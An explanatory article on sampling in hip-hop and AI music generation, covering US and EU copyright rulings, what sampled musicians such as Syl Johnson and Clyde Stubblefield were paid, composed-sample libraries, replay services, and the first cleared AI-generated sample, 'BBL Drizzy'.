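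Ye's "Hurricane" is an even clearer comparison because it exists both with and without a sample. In 2018 four musicians created an instrumental called "MSD PT2". Ye's early versions of "Hurricane" sampled the recording, but the version on his 2021 album *Donda* did not. A company that had acquired rights from the musicians sued over both in *Artist Revenue Advocates v. Kanye Omari West* (2026), in the US District Court for the Central District of California. The company's expert accepted that the album version contained no sample, and a sample-detection test found none. Judge Michelle Williams Court cited section 114(b) in rejecting the recording claim against the album version, but let the claim over the earlier versions go to trial.

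In May 2026 a jury ordered Ye and three of his companies to pay $438,558 for using the recording at a *Donda* listening party, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jury orders Kanye West to pay over $438,000 over unauthorized sample*. The company recovered nothing under the recording copyright for the album version, which won a Grammy.

The case did not establish that artists can replay music without clearance. The company's expert described the start of the album version as a "minimally adapted replay" of the musicians' bass line and chords, though Ye's expert disputed how much the works had in common. Judge Court did not have to resolve that dispute, because US law requires a signed document to transfer a copyright and the company had no valid one for the composition. An owner with the right paperwork could have taken the composition claim further.

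### One loop made three ways

Suppose a producer wants four bars from an invented 1974 soul single in which a singer delivers a line of the chorus over an electric piano. The producer could cut the passage from the record, ask a music generator for something like it, or upload the record to a generator and ask for a new version. US law would probably treat the three loops as follows:

| How the producer makes the loop | Permission for the master | Permission for the composition |
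|---|---|---|
| Cuts it from the record | Needed, unless fair use applies | Needed, unless fair use applies |
| Generates it from a text prompt | Probably not needed, but untested | Needed if it reproduces a protected melody or words |
| Generates it from an upload | Unsettled | Needed if the protected melody or words survive |

The loop cut from the record contains its actual sounds, so the owner of the master has a straightforward claim. Changing the pitch or speed doesn't remove that claim, because section 114(b) also covers sounds that someone has rearranged or altered. Using the chorus line also gives the songwriters a claim, which would be weaker if the producer had taken only a held chord. In the earlier case *Newton v. Diamond*, the Beastie Boys used a six-second passage, three sung notes over a flute, more than forty times in one song. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not infringe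 the composition, because an average audience would not recognise the composer's work in it.

For the second loop, the producer types a description of a 1974 soul ballad and gets four bars with a different melody and lyrics. Nobody owns falsetto singing or the sound of an electric piano. If the generator has made new audio, the closest comparison is a band imitating an old record, and the producer would need neither licence.

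The generator might also return the melody of a real song. New audio is no defence against the songwriter in that case, because section 114(b) limits only the rights in recordings. The Munich Regional Court found on 31 July 2026 that Suno's model had memorised songs and could reproduce them from fairly simple prompts (Morrison Foerster, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, 2026). The judgment, which is not final, covered six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno argued that the songs were not recognisable in the outputs and that the outputs resulted mainly from the other side's prompts (CMS, 2026).

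A producer who gets such a melody may never have heard the original. In the United States, a songwriter usually proves copying by showing that the accused had access to the song and that the two works are substantially similar. It is unclear whether training an AI system on a song would count as access by the producer who typed the prompt. Either way, the producer cannot compare the loop with every song used in training, so they cannot rule out a claim before release.

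The third loop is legally the riskier of the two generated ones. If it keeps the chorus melody and words, the songwriters have the same claim as over a replay. Whether it infringes the master is harder to judge. If the generator takes only the notes from the upload and produces all the sound afresh, the result is much like a replay by a hired band. If it keeps parts of the singer's recorded voice and changes the rest, it may have altered "the actual sounds fixed in the sound recording", which the master's owner controls. The producer may have no way of telling which has happened. Uploading the record also makes a copy of it, which could infringe even if the new loop does not.

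The upload could also change what an owner can prove. Richardson lost because he had no evidence of how the producer made the hit. If a music generator keeps a log of the files its users upload, an owner could demand that log in a lawsuit and use it to show that the producer started with the record. A saved text prompt could help a producer show that he didn't.

### How far the imitation rule covers AI

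Suno has argued for a very broad reading of section 114(b) in a lawsuit brought by the country musician Tony Justice and other independent artists. In August 2025 its lawyers said that even an output that sounded identical to a recording would not infringe the master unless it contained an actual sample "in the manner of a collage", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*.

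The wording of the Act gives Suno a good case for ordinary outputs. The Act doesn't require an imitation to have a human performer, and the Seventh Circuit has since confirmed that similarity alone is not enough to prove infringement. But the 1976 House report describes imitation in terms of performers and performances, and an owner could dispute that a system trained on a record works "independently" of it. Section 114(b) also protects against copies that "directly or indirectly recapture" the original sounds. That phrase would matter most if a generator had memorised a passage and reproduced it almost exactly, and much less if it had produced a new melody in a familiar style.

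On 20 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed the Justice lawsuit to continue without resolving this question. He refused to dismiss the claim that Suno's outputs infringe the musicians' copyrights. Their complaint does not identify any output that copies their own songs, but it gives about 100 examples that replicate or resemble other people's songs, and Saylor found it plausible that Suno had done the same with theirs. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* quotes him as writing that whether they can prove it is "a question for another day". The summary in Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) mentions no decision on section 114(b).

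Musicians can therefore imitate a master recording freely, but US courts have not yet confirmed that a music generator can. Even a ruling for Suno on this point would not settle whether the company could lawfully train on the records, or whether anyone owns the loops its generator produces.

### Recognition in European law

In 1997 Moses Pelham produced "Nur mir" for the German rapper Sabrina Setlur and looped a rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" throughout the song, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber defines the pastiche exception in EU copyright law* (2026). Kraftwerk's founders sued over the sample, which lasts about two seconds, and the dispute has occupied European courts for more than twenty years. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that sampling a recording without permission can infringe the producer's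 rights, but not if the sample is altered so much that listeners cannot recognise it. For heavily disguised samples, this is close to the Ninth Circuit's position.

EU law lets member states allow copying for "pastiche", so a recognisable sample can also be lawful. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026) explained that the new work must recall an existing one, differ noticeably from it and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue. A tribute or an open imitation of style can qualify. No one has to prove the artist's intention, as long as someone who knows the original can recognise the dialogue.

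The judges sent the case back to Germany's Federal Court of Justice to apply this test. That court had asked them only about use after 7 June 2021, when Germany's pastiche exception took effect. It had already noted a lower court's findings, which help Pelham, that "Nur mir" engages artistically with the Kraftwerk rhythm and recognisably alludes to it.

The exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism. A loop generated from a text prompt would need the exception only if it reproduced protected parts of an existing work. A producer who uploaded a soul record, kept its melody and passed the result off as a dollar-bin find would have trouble arguing that the loop was in open dialogue with the original.

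## What sampled musicians were paid: Syl Johnson, Clyde Stubblefield and the Winstons

A producer who uses a generated sample instead of clearing an old record keeps money that would have gone to the record's copyright owners, who are often not the musicians who played on it. Three of the best-known sample sources date from 1967 to 1969, and the musicians who made them fared very differently.

### Syl Johnson and "Different Strokes"

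Syl Johnson was a Chicago soul singer whose 1967 single "Different Strokes" reached number 17 on Billboard's R&B chart. The song opens with Johnson's grunts, a giggle from the singer Minnie Riperton and a drum break by Morris Jennings. At least 330 rap songs have sampled it, including Public Enemy's "Fight the Power", according to the WhoSampled count in The Fader's *Soul legend Syl Johnson dies at 85* (2022).

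Johnson learned of the sampling when a rapper sent him her cassette and a royalty cheque, according to *Syl Johnson*, Film Threat's review of a documentary about him. He then offered neighbourhood children $100 for each tape they found with his music on it. His daughter remembered buying cassettes and listening for "his 'wow!' and his 'aw!'" (Sisario, 2022, *Syl Johnson, soul singer with a cult following, dies at 85*).

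Some rappers paid willingly. RZA, the Wu-Tang Clan's producer, told his lawyer to "give the man a nice check" because he wanted to use more of Johnson's music, according to Ink 19's *Syl Johnson* (2016). In The Village Voice's *Q&A*, a 2010 interview, Johnson said the group paid for "Different Strokes" and then for seven more of his songs. He used Kid Rock's money to buy new hybrid cars for himself and his son. "I'll never have to worry about money again because of the rappers," he said. *The Real Syl*, a magazine profile, reports that he earned far more from samples than from all his own records, though much of the money came only after he sued.

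Johnson gave no sums for these deals, but some figures came out in a lawsuit he lost. In 1993 the rap group Cypress Hill looped 2.5 seconds of his 1969 song "Is It Because I'm Black" through a 77-second interlude without his permission. Johnson sued ten years later and asked for $29 million. During the case, Cypress Hill paid Sunlight Records roughly $25,000 for a licence. Sunlight belonged to a co-owner of Johnson's old label and claimed all rights in the song.

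Johnson had sued over the wrong copyright. According to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Johnson v. Cypress Hill* (2011), the recordings he had registered did not include the song, and federal copyright did not then cover recordings made before 15 February 1972. Congress did not give the owners of those older recordings federal remedies until 2018. Johnson had also co-written the song, but he tried to switch to a claim over the composition after more than four years, and the trial judge refused to allow it. The judge ordered him to pay about $332,600 towards Cypress Hill's legal fees and costs, roughly thirteen times the $25,000 or so that a record company had collected for the sample.

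Johnson did better against Jay-Z and Kanye West. In 2010 West's lawyers were negotiating over the sample of "Different Strokes" in "The Joy" with the Numero Group, the Chicago reissue label that had just put out a boxed set of Johnson's work. The talks failed and West left the song off his album, but it came out in 2011 on *Watch the Throne*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Note to Kanye and Jay-Z*. Johnson sued, and the rappers' representatives argued that federal copyright did not cover a 1967 record. They settled with Johnson in 2012 on undisclosed terms, as Exclaim!'s *Jay-Z Kanye West Settle Syl Johnson Lawsuit* reports.

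Johnson told Rogers (2010), in *Father of the Style*, that two bandmates, John Cameron and John Zachary, took the writers' share of "Different Strokes" while he took the publishing, which he later lost and then recovered. The title came from a man called Little Oscar, who used to shout the phrase at the club. Johnson mentioned no share for Oscar, Jennings or Riperton, although Jennings's drums and Riperton's laugh are much of what producers sampled.

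### Clyde Stubblefield and "Funky Drummer"

James Brown's band recorded "Funky Drummer" in Cincinnati on 20 November 1969. More than five minutes in, Brown had the other musicians stop while Clyde Stubblefield kept drumming for eight bars, about 20 seconds. The single peaked at number 51 on the US pop chart. In 1986 a compilation album made the full nine-minute recording available, and producers took the drum loop from that album. *Pride and pain* (Papineau, 2020) reports that WhoSampled listed 1,572 songs using the loop by February 2020.

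Stubblefield made up the pattern himself and received a session fee. In a 2009 documentary, he said Brown "didn't tell me what to play" and added, "I played what I felt but he owned it." Brown typically hired musicians on a "work-for-hire" basis, which gives ownership of the work to the person who commissions it, and generally credited himself as sole author, according to The Conversation's *Funky Drummer*.

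Many early producers paid nobody for Clyde Stubblefield's drum break. Crikey's *Clyde Stubbefield* points out that when somebody did pay, the songwriting money went to James Brown. "I got none of it," Stubblefield said in a 2012 interview quoted in Not So Modern Drummer's *Clyde Stubblefield Dead at 73 Famous as Drummer for James Brown*. He may have received something, since ArtsJournal's *Clyde Stubblefield, Drummer To James Brown And Famed Solo Performer* says he saw "very little" in royalties.

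The best-documented sum in Stubblefield's story is a gift from Prince, who had sampled "Funky Drummer" on two songs. Around 2000 Stubblefield owed $90,000 for cancer treatment, and Prince paid the whole bill. Stubblefield also tried to earn from sampling directly by recording a set of new beats. Producers could license them with a simple form in exchange for 15 per cent of sales, according to Drumhead Authority.

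### The Winstons and "Amen, Brother"

"Amen, Brother" was the B-side of a 1969 single by the Winstons, an American soul group. Gregory Coleman's drum break lasts about seven seconds and appears in thousands of tracks, including ones by N.W.A, Amy Winehouse and Oasis. Unlike Stubblefield's band, the Winstons had a member who held the copyright, Richard Spencer, who led the group and played saxophone. He didn't learn about the sampling until 1996. US law generally gives an owner three years to sue over an infringement, so by then it was too late to sue over many of the early uses. According to Fact (2015), the copyright holders had never earned any money from the sampling because of time limits and changes in copyright law.

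In 2015 two British DJs, Martyn Webster and Steve Theobald, started an online collection for Spencer. Webster told Vice that he had no idea what target to set and chose £1,000. They raised £24,000. The campaign's own page, GoFundMe's *The Winstons Amen Breakbeat Gesture*, describes the money as a voluntary gesture of goodwill and not as royalties or clearance, though The Independent's *Frontman of The Winstons finally paid for Amen Break drum sample* presented it as payment for the sample. Even if only 2,000 tracks used the break, the total came to £12 a track. Coleman, who played the break, had died homeless in 2006 without receiving any royalties.

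### How the money from a cleared sample divides

The record company that owns the master receives the payment for the recording. It owes part of this to the featured artist, the singer or band named on the record, if their contract gives them a share of licensing income. Record companies commonly first deduct any advances and recording costs they haven't yet recovered, so an artist whose records never earned back those sums may receive nothing. The publisher collects the payment for the composition and passes on the songwriters' share. Session players who took a flat fee get no share of either payment unless a contract or union agreement gives them one.

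Artists and owners rarely publish their royalty rates. One known rate is the 5.33 per cent that Kanye West agreed to pay on each copy of his 2010 song "Power", which samples King Crimson's "21st Century Schizoid Man". Loudwire's *Kanye West King Crimson Lawsuit Settled* reports that the company that held the rights later sued because it believed it was getting less than that on streams.

The figures in this example are assumed. A rap song built on a soul loop earns $100,000 from its recording and $20,000 from its composition. The owner of the old master gets 5 per cent of the recording income, including a $3,000 advance. The publisher of the old song gets half of the new composition, also with a $3,000 advance.

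Five per cent of $100,000 is $5,000. The advance counts towards that, so the record company receives $3,000 before release and $2,000 later. Half of the composition income is $10,000, of which the publisher receives $3,000 before release and $7,000 later. Together they get $15,000, an eighth of what the song earns. Suppose also that the record company passes half of its money to the singer, and the publisher half of its money to the songwriters. The last column of the table shows what happens if the producer uses a generated sample that copies no protected melody or words:

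| Assumed example | Cleared sample | Generated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old record's company | $2,500 | $0 |
| Old record's singer | $2,500 | $0 |
| Old song's publisher | $5,000 | $0 |
| Old song's writers | $5,000 | $0 |
| Old record's session players | $0 | $0 |
| Rapper, producer and others behind the new song | $105,000 | $120,000 |

Any payment from an AI company for training on the old record would be separate from these sums. Whoever releases the new song would also save the clearance agent's fee.

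One person can hold several of these positions. A singer with Johnson's rights in "Different Strokes" would lose $7,500 if he also owned the publishing, and $10,000 if he owned the master as well. A drummer in Stubblefield's position would lose no fee, because he would not have received one.

The loss also depends on how well the new song does. If it earned only $2,000 in total, the owners of the old record would still keep their $6,000 in advances. Most songs earn little, so the advances are usually all the owners would have received.

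The table assumes that the producer would otherwise have cleared a sample, which most small acts can't afford to do. If only one in ten of the producers using generated samples would have paid, the average loss would be $1,500 a song instead of $15,000. But some of the other nine would have sampled an old record without permission, and Johnson earned much of his money by catching people who did that. A generated loop contains none of the old recording, such as the "wow!" that a child recognised on a cassette. Unless the loop copies a melody or words, the record's owner loses the chance of a later claim as well as the fee.

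### What a sample does for the old record

A sample can also lead listeners back to the original song. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2018) studied songs sampled by hits in Billboard's year-end charts for 2006 to 2015 and found that sales of the older songs rose afterwards. They reported that the rise was statistically significant at 99.99 per cent, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation but doesn't show how large the rise was. They studied only samples in big hits, which are the most likely to make listeners curious about a source.

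Schuster had found the same pattern earlier with *All Day*, an album that Girl Talk assembled from unlicensed samples. The evidence was weaker, though. TorrentFreak's *Getting Sampled by Girl Talk Boosts Sales, Research Finds* reports a confidence level of 92.5 per cent, below the customary 95.

*Do Songs Become More Popular After Being Sampled?* (Beaven, 2022), a student paper from the University of Warwick, found that Spotify users added older songs to playlists at a 20 to 40 per cent higher rate for seven weeks after a popular new song sampled them. The effect shrank or disappeared if the older song was already well known or if both songs belonged to the same genre. An obscure soul single therefore has more to gain from being sampled in a rap hit than a James Brown classic does.

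The extra income may still be small. Suppose an old single earns $400 a month from streaming, and its streams rise by 30 per cent for seven weeks. The increase would bring in about $190, far less than the advances in the example above. Listeners who add the song to a playlist may keep playing it for years, so the total could be much higher.

Dos Santos and Figueiredo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sampling, Remixes, and Covers on Original Song Popularity*, found that most originals get no measurable benefit from being sampled, remixed or covered. They compared Google searches for the older song in the twelve months before and after the new one came out, across 884 cases. Searches changed abruptly at the release in 82 cases, while chance alone would produce about 44 at the threshold they used. In a second test, searches for the new song helped to predict later searches for the old one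 in 117 cases. Altogether, 182 cases, about a fifth, showed at least one of these patterns.

Even a fifth may be too high. The researchers dropped songs that showed no search interest at any point, which are songs that a sample failed to revive. Some of the abrupt changes were also falls, such as the drop in searches for Lana Del Rey's "Summertime Sadness" after she reused it in another of her songs. Several of the rises faded within months, including the one for Warren Zevon's "Werewolves of London" after Kid Rock borrowed from it.

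A few songs gained a great deal from being sampled. Google recorded no searches for Etta James's 1962 song "Something's Got a Hold on Me" until Flo Rida sampled it in 2011. Dos Santos and Figueiredo set such cases aside as outliers, which is reasonable for judging the usual effect. But the small chance of such a revival may be worth more to a forgotten singer than the usual effect.

A sample can also harm the original's reputation. In *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect* (2023), Bedi and Schuster report experiments in which people who thought badly of a new song also thought less of the song it sampled. An AI-generated sample avoids that risk, but leaves curious listeners with no original to look up.

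Rediscovery revived Johnson's career, but it is hard to tell how much sampling contributed. He had mostly retired when the Numero Group approached him in 2006, and he distrusted record companies so much that he held out for nearly four years. The boxed set introduced him to a new generation and led to sold-out shows and the documentary. Hip-hop producers had kept his music in circulation, but record collectors loved it too, and Numero specialises in researching forgotten artists, so it might have found him without the samples.

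In 2015, Stubblefield said, "No credit feels almost worse than no cash for it at this point." Formal clearance wouldn't have given him credit, because it credits the old song's writers on the new song, and Brown is the only credited writer of "Funky Drummer." People learned Stubblefield's name because fans, journalists and other drummers traced the break back to him, which they couldn't do with a generated break because no drummer played it.

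### Did clearance money reach the musicians?

Defenders of generated samples can reply that clearance money went largely to catalogue owners, so the people who played on old records lose little. All three cases give this argument some support. Sunlight Records was paid for Johnson's voice and Brown for Stubblefield's drumming, while nobody was paid for Coleman's. In WNYC Studios' *Silenced Samples*, the hip-hop writer Dan Charnas makes the related complaint that copyright owners and record labels "can charge anything they want" and so stop people from making music.

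The reply is right about session players but much weaker for singers and songwriters. Johnson was never a major star, and samples earned him more than his own records did. In the worked example, half of the $15,000 goes to the singer and the writers, though that share would shrink if the singer still owed the record company money or the writers had sold their rights. Three famous cases aren't enough to establish the usual split.

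A generated sample also doesn't correct the unfairness that the reply describes. The old record's drummer still gets nothing, and the rapper, the producer and whoever else owns the new song keep the $15,000.

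## Retro samples made by people before AI: the Kingsway Music Library and replays

Long before AI music generators existed, producers could get an old-sounding loop without paying the owner of an old hit. They could sample music commissioned for film and television, pay musicians to re-record a passage, or buy new recordings that other producers had made for sampling. If generated samples mostly replace these sources, much of the loss falls on people who make music today.

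### Library music

Companies commission library music and own it outright so they can license it cheaply to filmmakers and broadcasters. De Wolfe, founded in 1909, built the first library of recorded music in 1927, according to DJBooth (2019). Because it owns both the master and the composition, it can license a piece without consulting the musicians.

That suits hip-hop producers, who get a real old recording and have only one owner to ask for permission. Madlib built "Thuggin'", his 2011 track with Freddie Gibbs, on "Way Star", which De Wolfe had commissioned from a group called Rubba. Jay-Z and Drake have rapped over pieces from KPM, another library.

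### Frank Dukes and Kingsway

Frank Dukes is the professional name of Adam King Feeney, a Toronto producer who started out sampling old records. He told Noisey that clearance problems could get a song shelved, and that whoever owned the publishing might want all the money. In 2009 he used a piece by the Menahan Street Band, a New York soul group, in a beat for 50 Cent, and the band invited him to visit. Tingen (2022) reports in *Frank Dukes* that he watched the band record to tape on vintage equipment and thought the results sounded "texturally just like the records" he had been sampling. He began recording his own music the same way, then sampling it and sharing it with friends.

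This became the Kingsway Music Library, a catalogue of composed samples, meaning new music recorded for others to sample. Tingen dates it to 2011. Complex (2020) gives 2015, which must be too late, because Drake's "0 to 100 / The Catch Up" sampled a Kingsway piece in 2014. Dukes recorded the first volume to one-inch tape with rare vintage instruments, according to The Drum Broker's *Kingsway Music Library Vol. 1*.

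A reporter from Spin watched Dukes work in 2016. Dukes dropped the needle at random on a progressive rock record until he heard a few notes of a synthesiser solo that he liked. He had Kaan Gunesberk, a session musician, sing the melody with some changes, and played different chords under it. Then he raised the voice by an octave and added reverb. This took less than an hour. He left out the drums, which another producer would probably add later.

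Dukes told Tingen that he would never make something sound old just for the sake of it, but DJBooth writes that Kingsway samples have been "hiding in plain sight" on rap records because they evoke older music so well. Dukes also told Tingen that another producer, Nick Brongers, was making old-sounding samples before him.

Kanye West's "Real Friends" and J. Cole's "1985" both sample a Kingsway piece called "Couches", according to the list Kingsway Music Library publishes. The list also includes Kendrick Lamar's "untitled 07 | levitate" and "Half Manne Half Cocaine" from Gibbs and Madlib's *Bandana*, the album whose many samples took over a year to clear. Kingsway now claims over 100 volumes and hundreds of uses in songs.

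### What a composed sample costs

Kingsway sells its music in packs, which cost $40 to $80 in 2016. Under the terms described in *The Kingsway Basic License* (2021), the price covered use in a self-released song up to one million streams. The producer had to negotiate if the song passed that limit or a record company released it. For a record-company release, the producer also had to set aside 50 per cent of various earnings and credit the sample's maker as a co-producer. The terms did not make clear whether one sample's maker would get the whole 50 per cent. Kingsway has since updated its clearance policy, according to Kingsway Music Library's *FAQ*.

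Composed samples can still need clearance. Dukes told Spin that he generally split the publishing equally with the producer, and many owners of old songs ask for the same share. But the producer avoids the large upfront fee and deals with an owner who wants to approve the sample. Kingsway Music Library's product page, *Kingways Music Library Vol. 1 (Digital Download)*, listed the pack at $39.99 in March 2026 and describes clearance as "guaranteed", subject to negotiating terms in good faith.

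Some musicians whose records were sampled now compose samples themselves. The producer David Bendeth discovered that a 2018 single by Craig David and GoldLink used his 1981 track "I Was There" without permission. He settled with the record company, but other artists kept sampling his old music without asking. His son suggested that he make his own sample pack, and Bendeth recorded 17 tracks for Kingsway with two younger producers in ten days.

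Composing samples is now a trade of its own. Dukes told Tingen in 2022 that there were "kids everywhere" who only made loops for other producers, a job that had not existed when he began. Newer sellers offer terms similar to Kingsway's. WAVS's *Royalty vs Royalty Free* describes a class of samples that independent artists can release without clearance unless a major label distributes the track or it passes one million streams.

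### Replay companies

A producer who wants a particular old melody can hire a company to replay it, which leaves only the composition to clear.

Replay Heaven re-recorded most of what listeners hear in "Afraid to Feel", a dance hit by LF System built around a record by the 1970s group Silk. It used five performers and no equipment made after the 1970s. LF System received each instrument as a separate recording, which made the song easier to mix than if they had sampled the finished record. Replay Heaven also lists the rap duo Clipse's album *Let God Sort Em Out* among its projects.

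In an older interview with Sound on Sound, a partner in a replay company said clients bought replays to save money only about 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the jobs were about speed. Typically a record company had a release due on Monday, had just learned of an uncleared sample and wanted a replacement by Friday. Producers also use replays when an owner refuses to let them sample a recording. SCORCCiO's *SAMPLE THIS* describes how U2's record company refused a producer's request to sample the band. Within 14 days, SCORCCiO had replayed the passage and obtained permission for the composition.

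Getting permission for the composition can be the harder part. According to SCORCCiO's *PUBLISHING CLEARANCE SERVICE (PCS)*, Diplo and Sidepiece's "On My Mind" adapted 702's "Steelo", which had sampled Sting's music. So SCORCCiO had to get approval from six publishers of "Steelo" and from Sting.

Replay companies quote for each job, and the price rises with the length of the passage and the number of musicians. In the earlier example of a song earning $120,000, the owner of the old master received $5,000, and a clearance agent might charge another $850 to clear it. A replay would save money only if it cost less than $5,850.

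### Tracklib and Splice

Other services sell pre-cleared samples, with the terms of use settled in advance. Tracklib offers old commercial recordings. In 2024 its three plans cost $8.99, $13.99 and $19.99 a month, according to MusicTech's *Access “royalty-free loops and one-shots” with Tracklib’s new Sounds feature*. On the cheapest plan, a producer can license over 90 per cent of the catalogue for $50 a sample plus 2 to 20 per cent of revenue, depending on the sample's length. Subscribers to the other two plans pay no licensing fee, according to Tracklib's *Sample Clearance Demystified* (2025).

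For a song that earns $2,000, the cheapest plan would cost between $90 and $450 on top of the subscription. Ordinary clearance for the same song could cost $6,000 in advances. However, the catalogue lacks most famous hits and many obscure records.

Splice sells short new recordings, including loops and single drum hits. In November 2026 its "Sounds" plan cost $12.99 a month, billed yearly, for about 100 downloads, and its "Creator" plan cost $19.99 for about 200, according to Splice's *Everything you need to finish your next release*. Subscribers who use their full allowance pay 10 to 13 cents a sample. They owe no royalties, even if the song is a hit.

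### Five routes compared

The price ranges for clearing an original and for the composition fee on a replay come from Fowlkes. Tracklib's guide gives a lower range for ordinary clearance, a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, even though Tracklib benefits if producers think clearance is expensive.

| Route | Cost to the producer | Time | Permission needed | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared original | $4,000–$20,000 upfront, plus royalties and up to half the new composition | Weeks to over a year | Master and composition | Record company and publisher, who may owe shares to the singer and writers |
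| Replay | A quote for each job, plus $2,000–$10,000 upfront and up to half the new composition | Days to record, often longer for permission | Composition | Replay company and its musicians, publisher and songwriters |
| Composed sample (Kingsway) | About $40 a pack, plus a negotiated share for bigger releases | Minutes to download, longer if the song needs clearance | Covered by the pack for small releases | Sample composer and seller |
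| Pre-cleared sample | Tracklib's cheapest plan: $8.99 a month, $50 a sample and 2–20% of revenue. Splice: from $12.99 a month | Minutes | Arranged by the service | Tracklib and the old record's owners, or Splice and the sample's maker |
| Generated sample | A monthly subscription | Seconds to minutes | Probably none for a text prompt, but untested; composition if it copies a protected melody or words | AI company |

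### Who loses work to generated samples

An AI-generated sample is most like one that a musician composed for producers to sample. Both give a producer old-sounding music that listeners won't recognise, at a price a beginner can afford. Producers who couldn't pay to clear a sample could already buy a Kingsway pack or a month of Splice, so AI generators are most likely to replace those purchases.

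Switching from a $40 sample pack to AI-generated loops saves producers little money, but it lets them keep the half of the publishing that a sample composer would want from a hit. A generated loop is also less likely to turn up in somebody else's song. Drake, Logic, Tinashe, Yuna and Curren$y all released songs that sampled the same Kingsway piece, "Vibez".

Famous records are harder to replace with AI, because producers often sample them so that people will recognise them. Niki Zahedi, a music manager, told Fortune (2024) that AI could remove many of the problems of clearing samples but couldn't generate the clips of famous copyrighted songs that many producers want. An obscure soul single is easier to replace, since a producer who chose it only for its electric piano may do just as well with a generated one.

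Session players have more to lose from the decline of composed samples and replays than from the decline of sample clearance. The drummer on a 1969 record usually gets nothing when somebody clears a sample of it, but the five performers on "Afraid to Feel" were doing new work. The Decoder, citing Rolling Stone, reports that session musicians who used to record demos are getting fewer jobs, but it would be a guess to apply that to samples.

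Replay companies are in a different position because their customers want a specific melody, which a text prompt is unlikely to produce. Uploading the original song to Suno might produce it, and would be faster than any studio, which matters if most customers are paying for speed. But Suno's rules forbid such uploads, and the composition would still need clearing.

Sample sellers could lose more sales to generated samples than the owners of old records do, but less money. Suppose 100 producers each make a song with a generated sample. Without a generator, 5 would have cleared an old record, 35 would have sampled one without permission and 60 would have bought a $40 pack. If each clearance had brought in $6,000 in advances, the owners of old records would lose $30,000 and the sample sellers $2,400.

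These proportions are invented, but the price difference is real. Sample composers and session players probably lose work far more often than record owners lose a licence. The owners could still lose more money, unless almost none of the producers would have paid for clearance or several of the songs became hits that owed a composer half the publishing.

### Whether people will pay more for human-made samples

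Lukas Lyrestam, co-founder of the sample company UNDRGRND Sounds, told Magnetic Magazine in April 2025 that AI-generated music was pastiche and that producers would keep paying for better material. He thought there might be "a little dip" in sales but called demand healthy. He also said that searching for the right sample was creative in itself. Tracklib's 2025 survey lends this some support, since 81 per cent of the producers who did not use AI cited creative reasons.

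Lyrestam was talking about electronic music, and he said AI did badly at his kind because there was less of it to train on. That argument applies poorly to soul, since record companies released a great deal of soul and funk in the 1960s and 1970s. A producer looking for a retro sample may also want pastiche. Lyrestam spoke almost a year before Guru made his estimate, and generators have improved since.

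Several sellers now advertise their music as made by people. The Drum Broker, a shop that stocks Kingsway and many similar libraries, promises in its *AI Policy* that it sells no AI-generated samples. Sonoton, a large library of music for film and television, made a similar commitment to human composers in June 2026, as Mixdown reports in *Sonoton Music commits to 100% human-made music amid the AI gold rush* (2026). These companies evidently believe that some customers care, but neither statement includes sales figures showing that customers will pay more.

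A better reason to expect a premium for composed samples is that Kingsway can sign an agreement covering a particular song, and the composer can explain how they wrote the music. That is worth something to a record company with a large release to protect. It is worth much less to beginners, who buy a lot of sample packs and whose songs may get only a few hundred streams.

Splice has tried to combine the two approaches. In April 2026 it released Variations, a tool that uses AI to change the structure, key or tempo of a sample from its catalogue. According to *Splice Extends Creator Compensation Model With New Generative AI Tools* (Hollabaugh, 2026), the sample's original maker gets paid when a producer uses the sample as a source and again when the producer downloads the result. The announcement does not give the rate. If a variation costs about as much as an ordinary download, the maker's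 share would be a few cents, and a sample composer would need thousands of these payments to match the publishing income from one modest hit.

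## "BBL Drizzy": the first cleared AI-generated sample

Producers who use generated samples rarely admit it, so there are few public examples of how the music business handles them. The best-documented case is "BBL Drizzy", a parody soul song that a comedian made with Udio in 2024 and Drake later rapped over. The lawyers who cleared the sample had no earlier deal to follow when they worked out who owned the song and what had to be paid for.

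### From a joke to a Drake verse

In April 2024, during a feud among several rappers, a Drake track attacking his rivals leaked online. Rick Ross replied within hours with his own track and coined the nickname "BBL Drizzy", according to Complex's *AI App Used to Make "BBL Drizzy" Sued by RIAA*. BBL stands for Brazilian butt lift, an operation Drake was rumoured to have had.

Willonius Hatcher, a comedy writer who performs as King Willonius, wrote lyrics about the nickname and put them into Udio, which generated the music and a vintage-sounding soul vocal. He told Roytburg (2024), in *AI-generated ‘BBL Drizzy’ started as a Drake joke*, that he was not a musician, and that without AI he would have needed a 1970s singer, a band and a studio, and "it just wouldn't have happened". If so, his use of Udio did not take work away from session musicians.

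On 5 May the producer Metro Boomin, who had taken the other side in the feud, posted an instrumental that sampled Hatcher's song. He offered $10,000 and a free beat for the best verse over it. The instrumental went viral, but he never released it on streaming services. In a Billboard story that Radio X republished, his lawyer, Uwonda Carter, explained that Metro Boomin's record company had told him he would have to clear the sample first, and that nobody knew how to clear an AI-generated song.

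Drake used the song anyway on Sexyy Red's "U My Everything", released on 24 May. The beat switches to "BBL Drizzy" in the middle of his verse, according to REVOLT's *Drake rapped over the "BBL Drizzy" beat and Twitter has thoughts*. Complex's *Drake and Sexyy Red Sampling "BBL Drizzy" Is Unchartered Territory* called this the first AI-generated sample on an official release. It was the first that anyone had identified, but another producer could have used one earlier without disclosing it.

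The case also differs from the practice Young Guru described because Drake wanted listeners to recognise the sample. The sample was a joke about him, so another generated soul loop would not have had the same effect.

### What the lawyers cleared

Hatcher's lawyer, Donald Woodard, learned of the sample on the day "U My Everything" came out. The two sides agreed on shares of the song on 28 May, four days later. Hatcher received a cash advance and part of the publishing income. Woodard kept both figures confidential. Hatcher called the agreement "a really good deal for all parties involved".

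The deal covered only Hatcher's lyrics, which were part of the composition. Woodard considered the master recording to be in the public domain, and so usable without permission, because Udio had generated it. "You only need to clear the human side of it, which is the publishing," he told Billboard.

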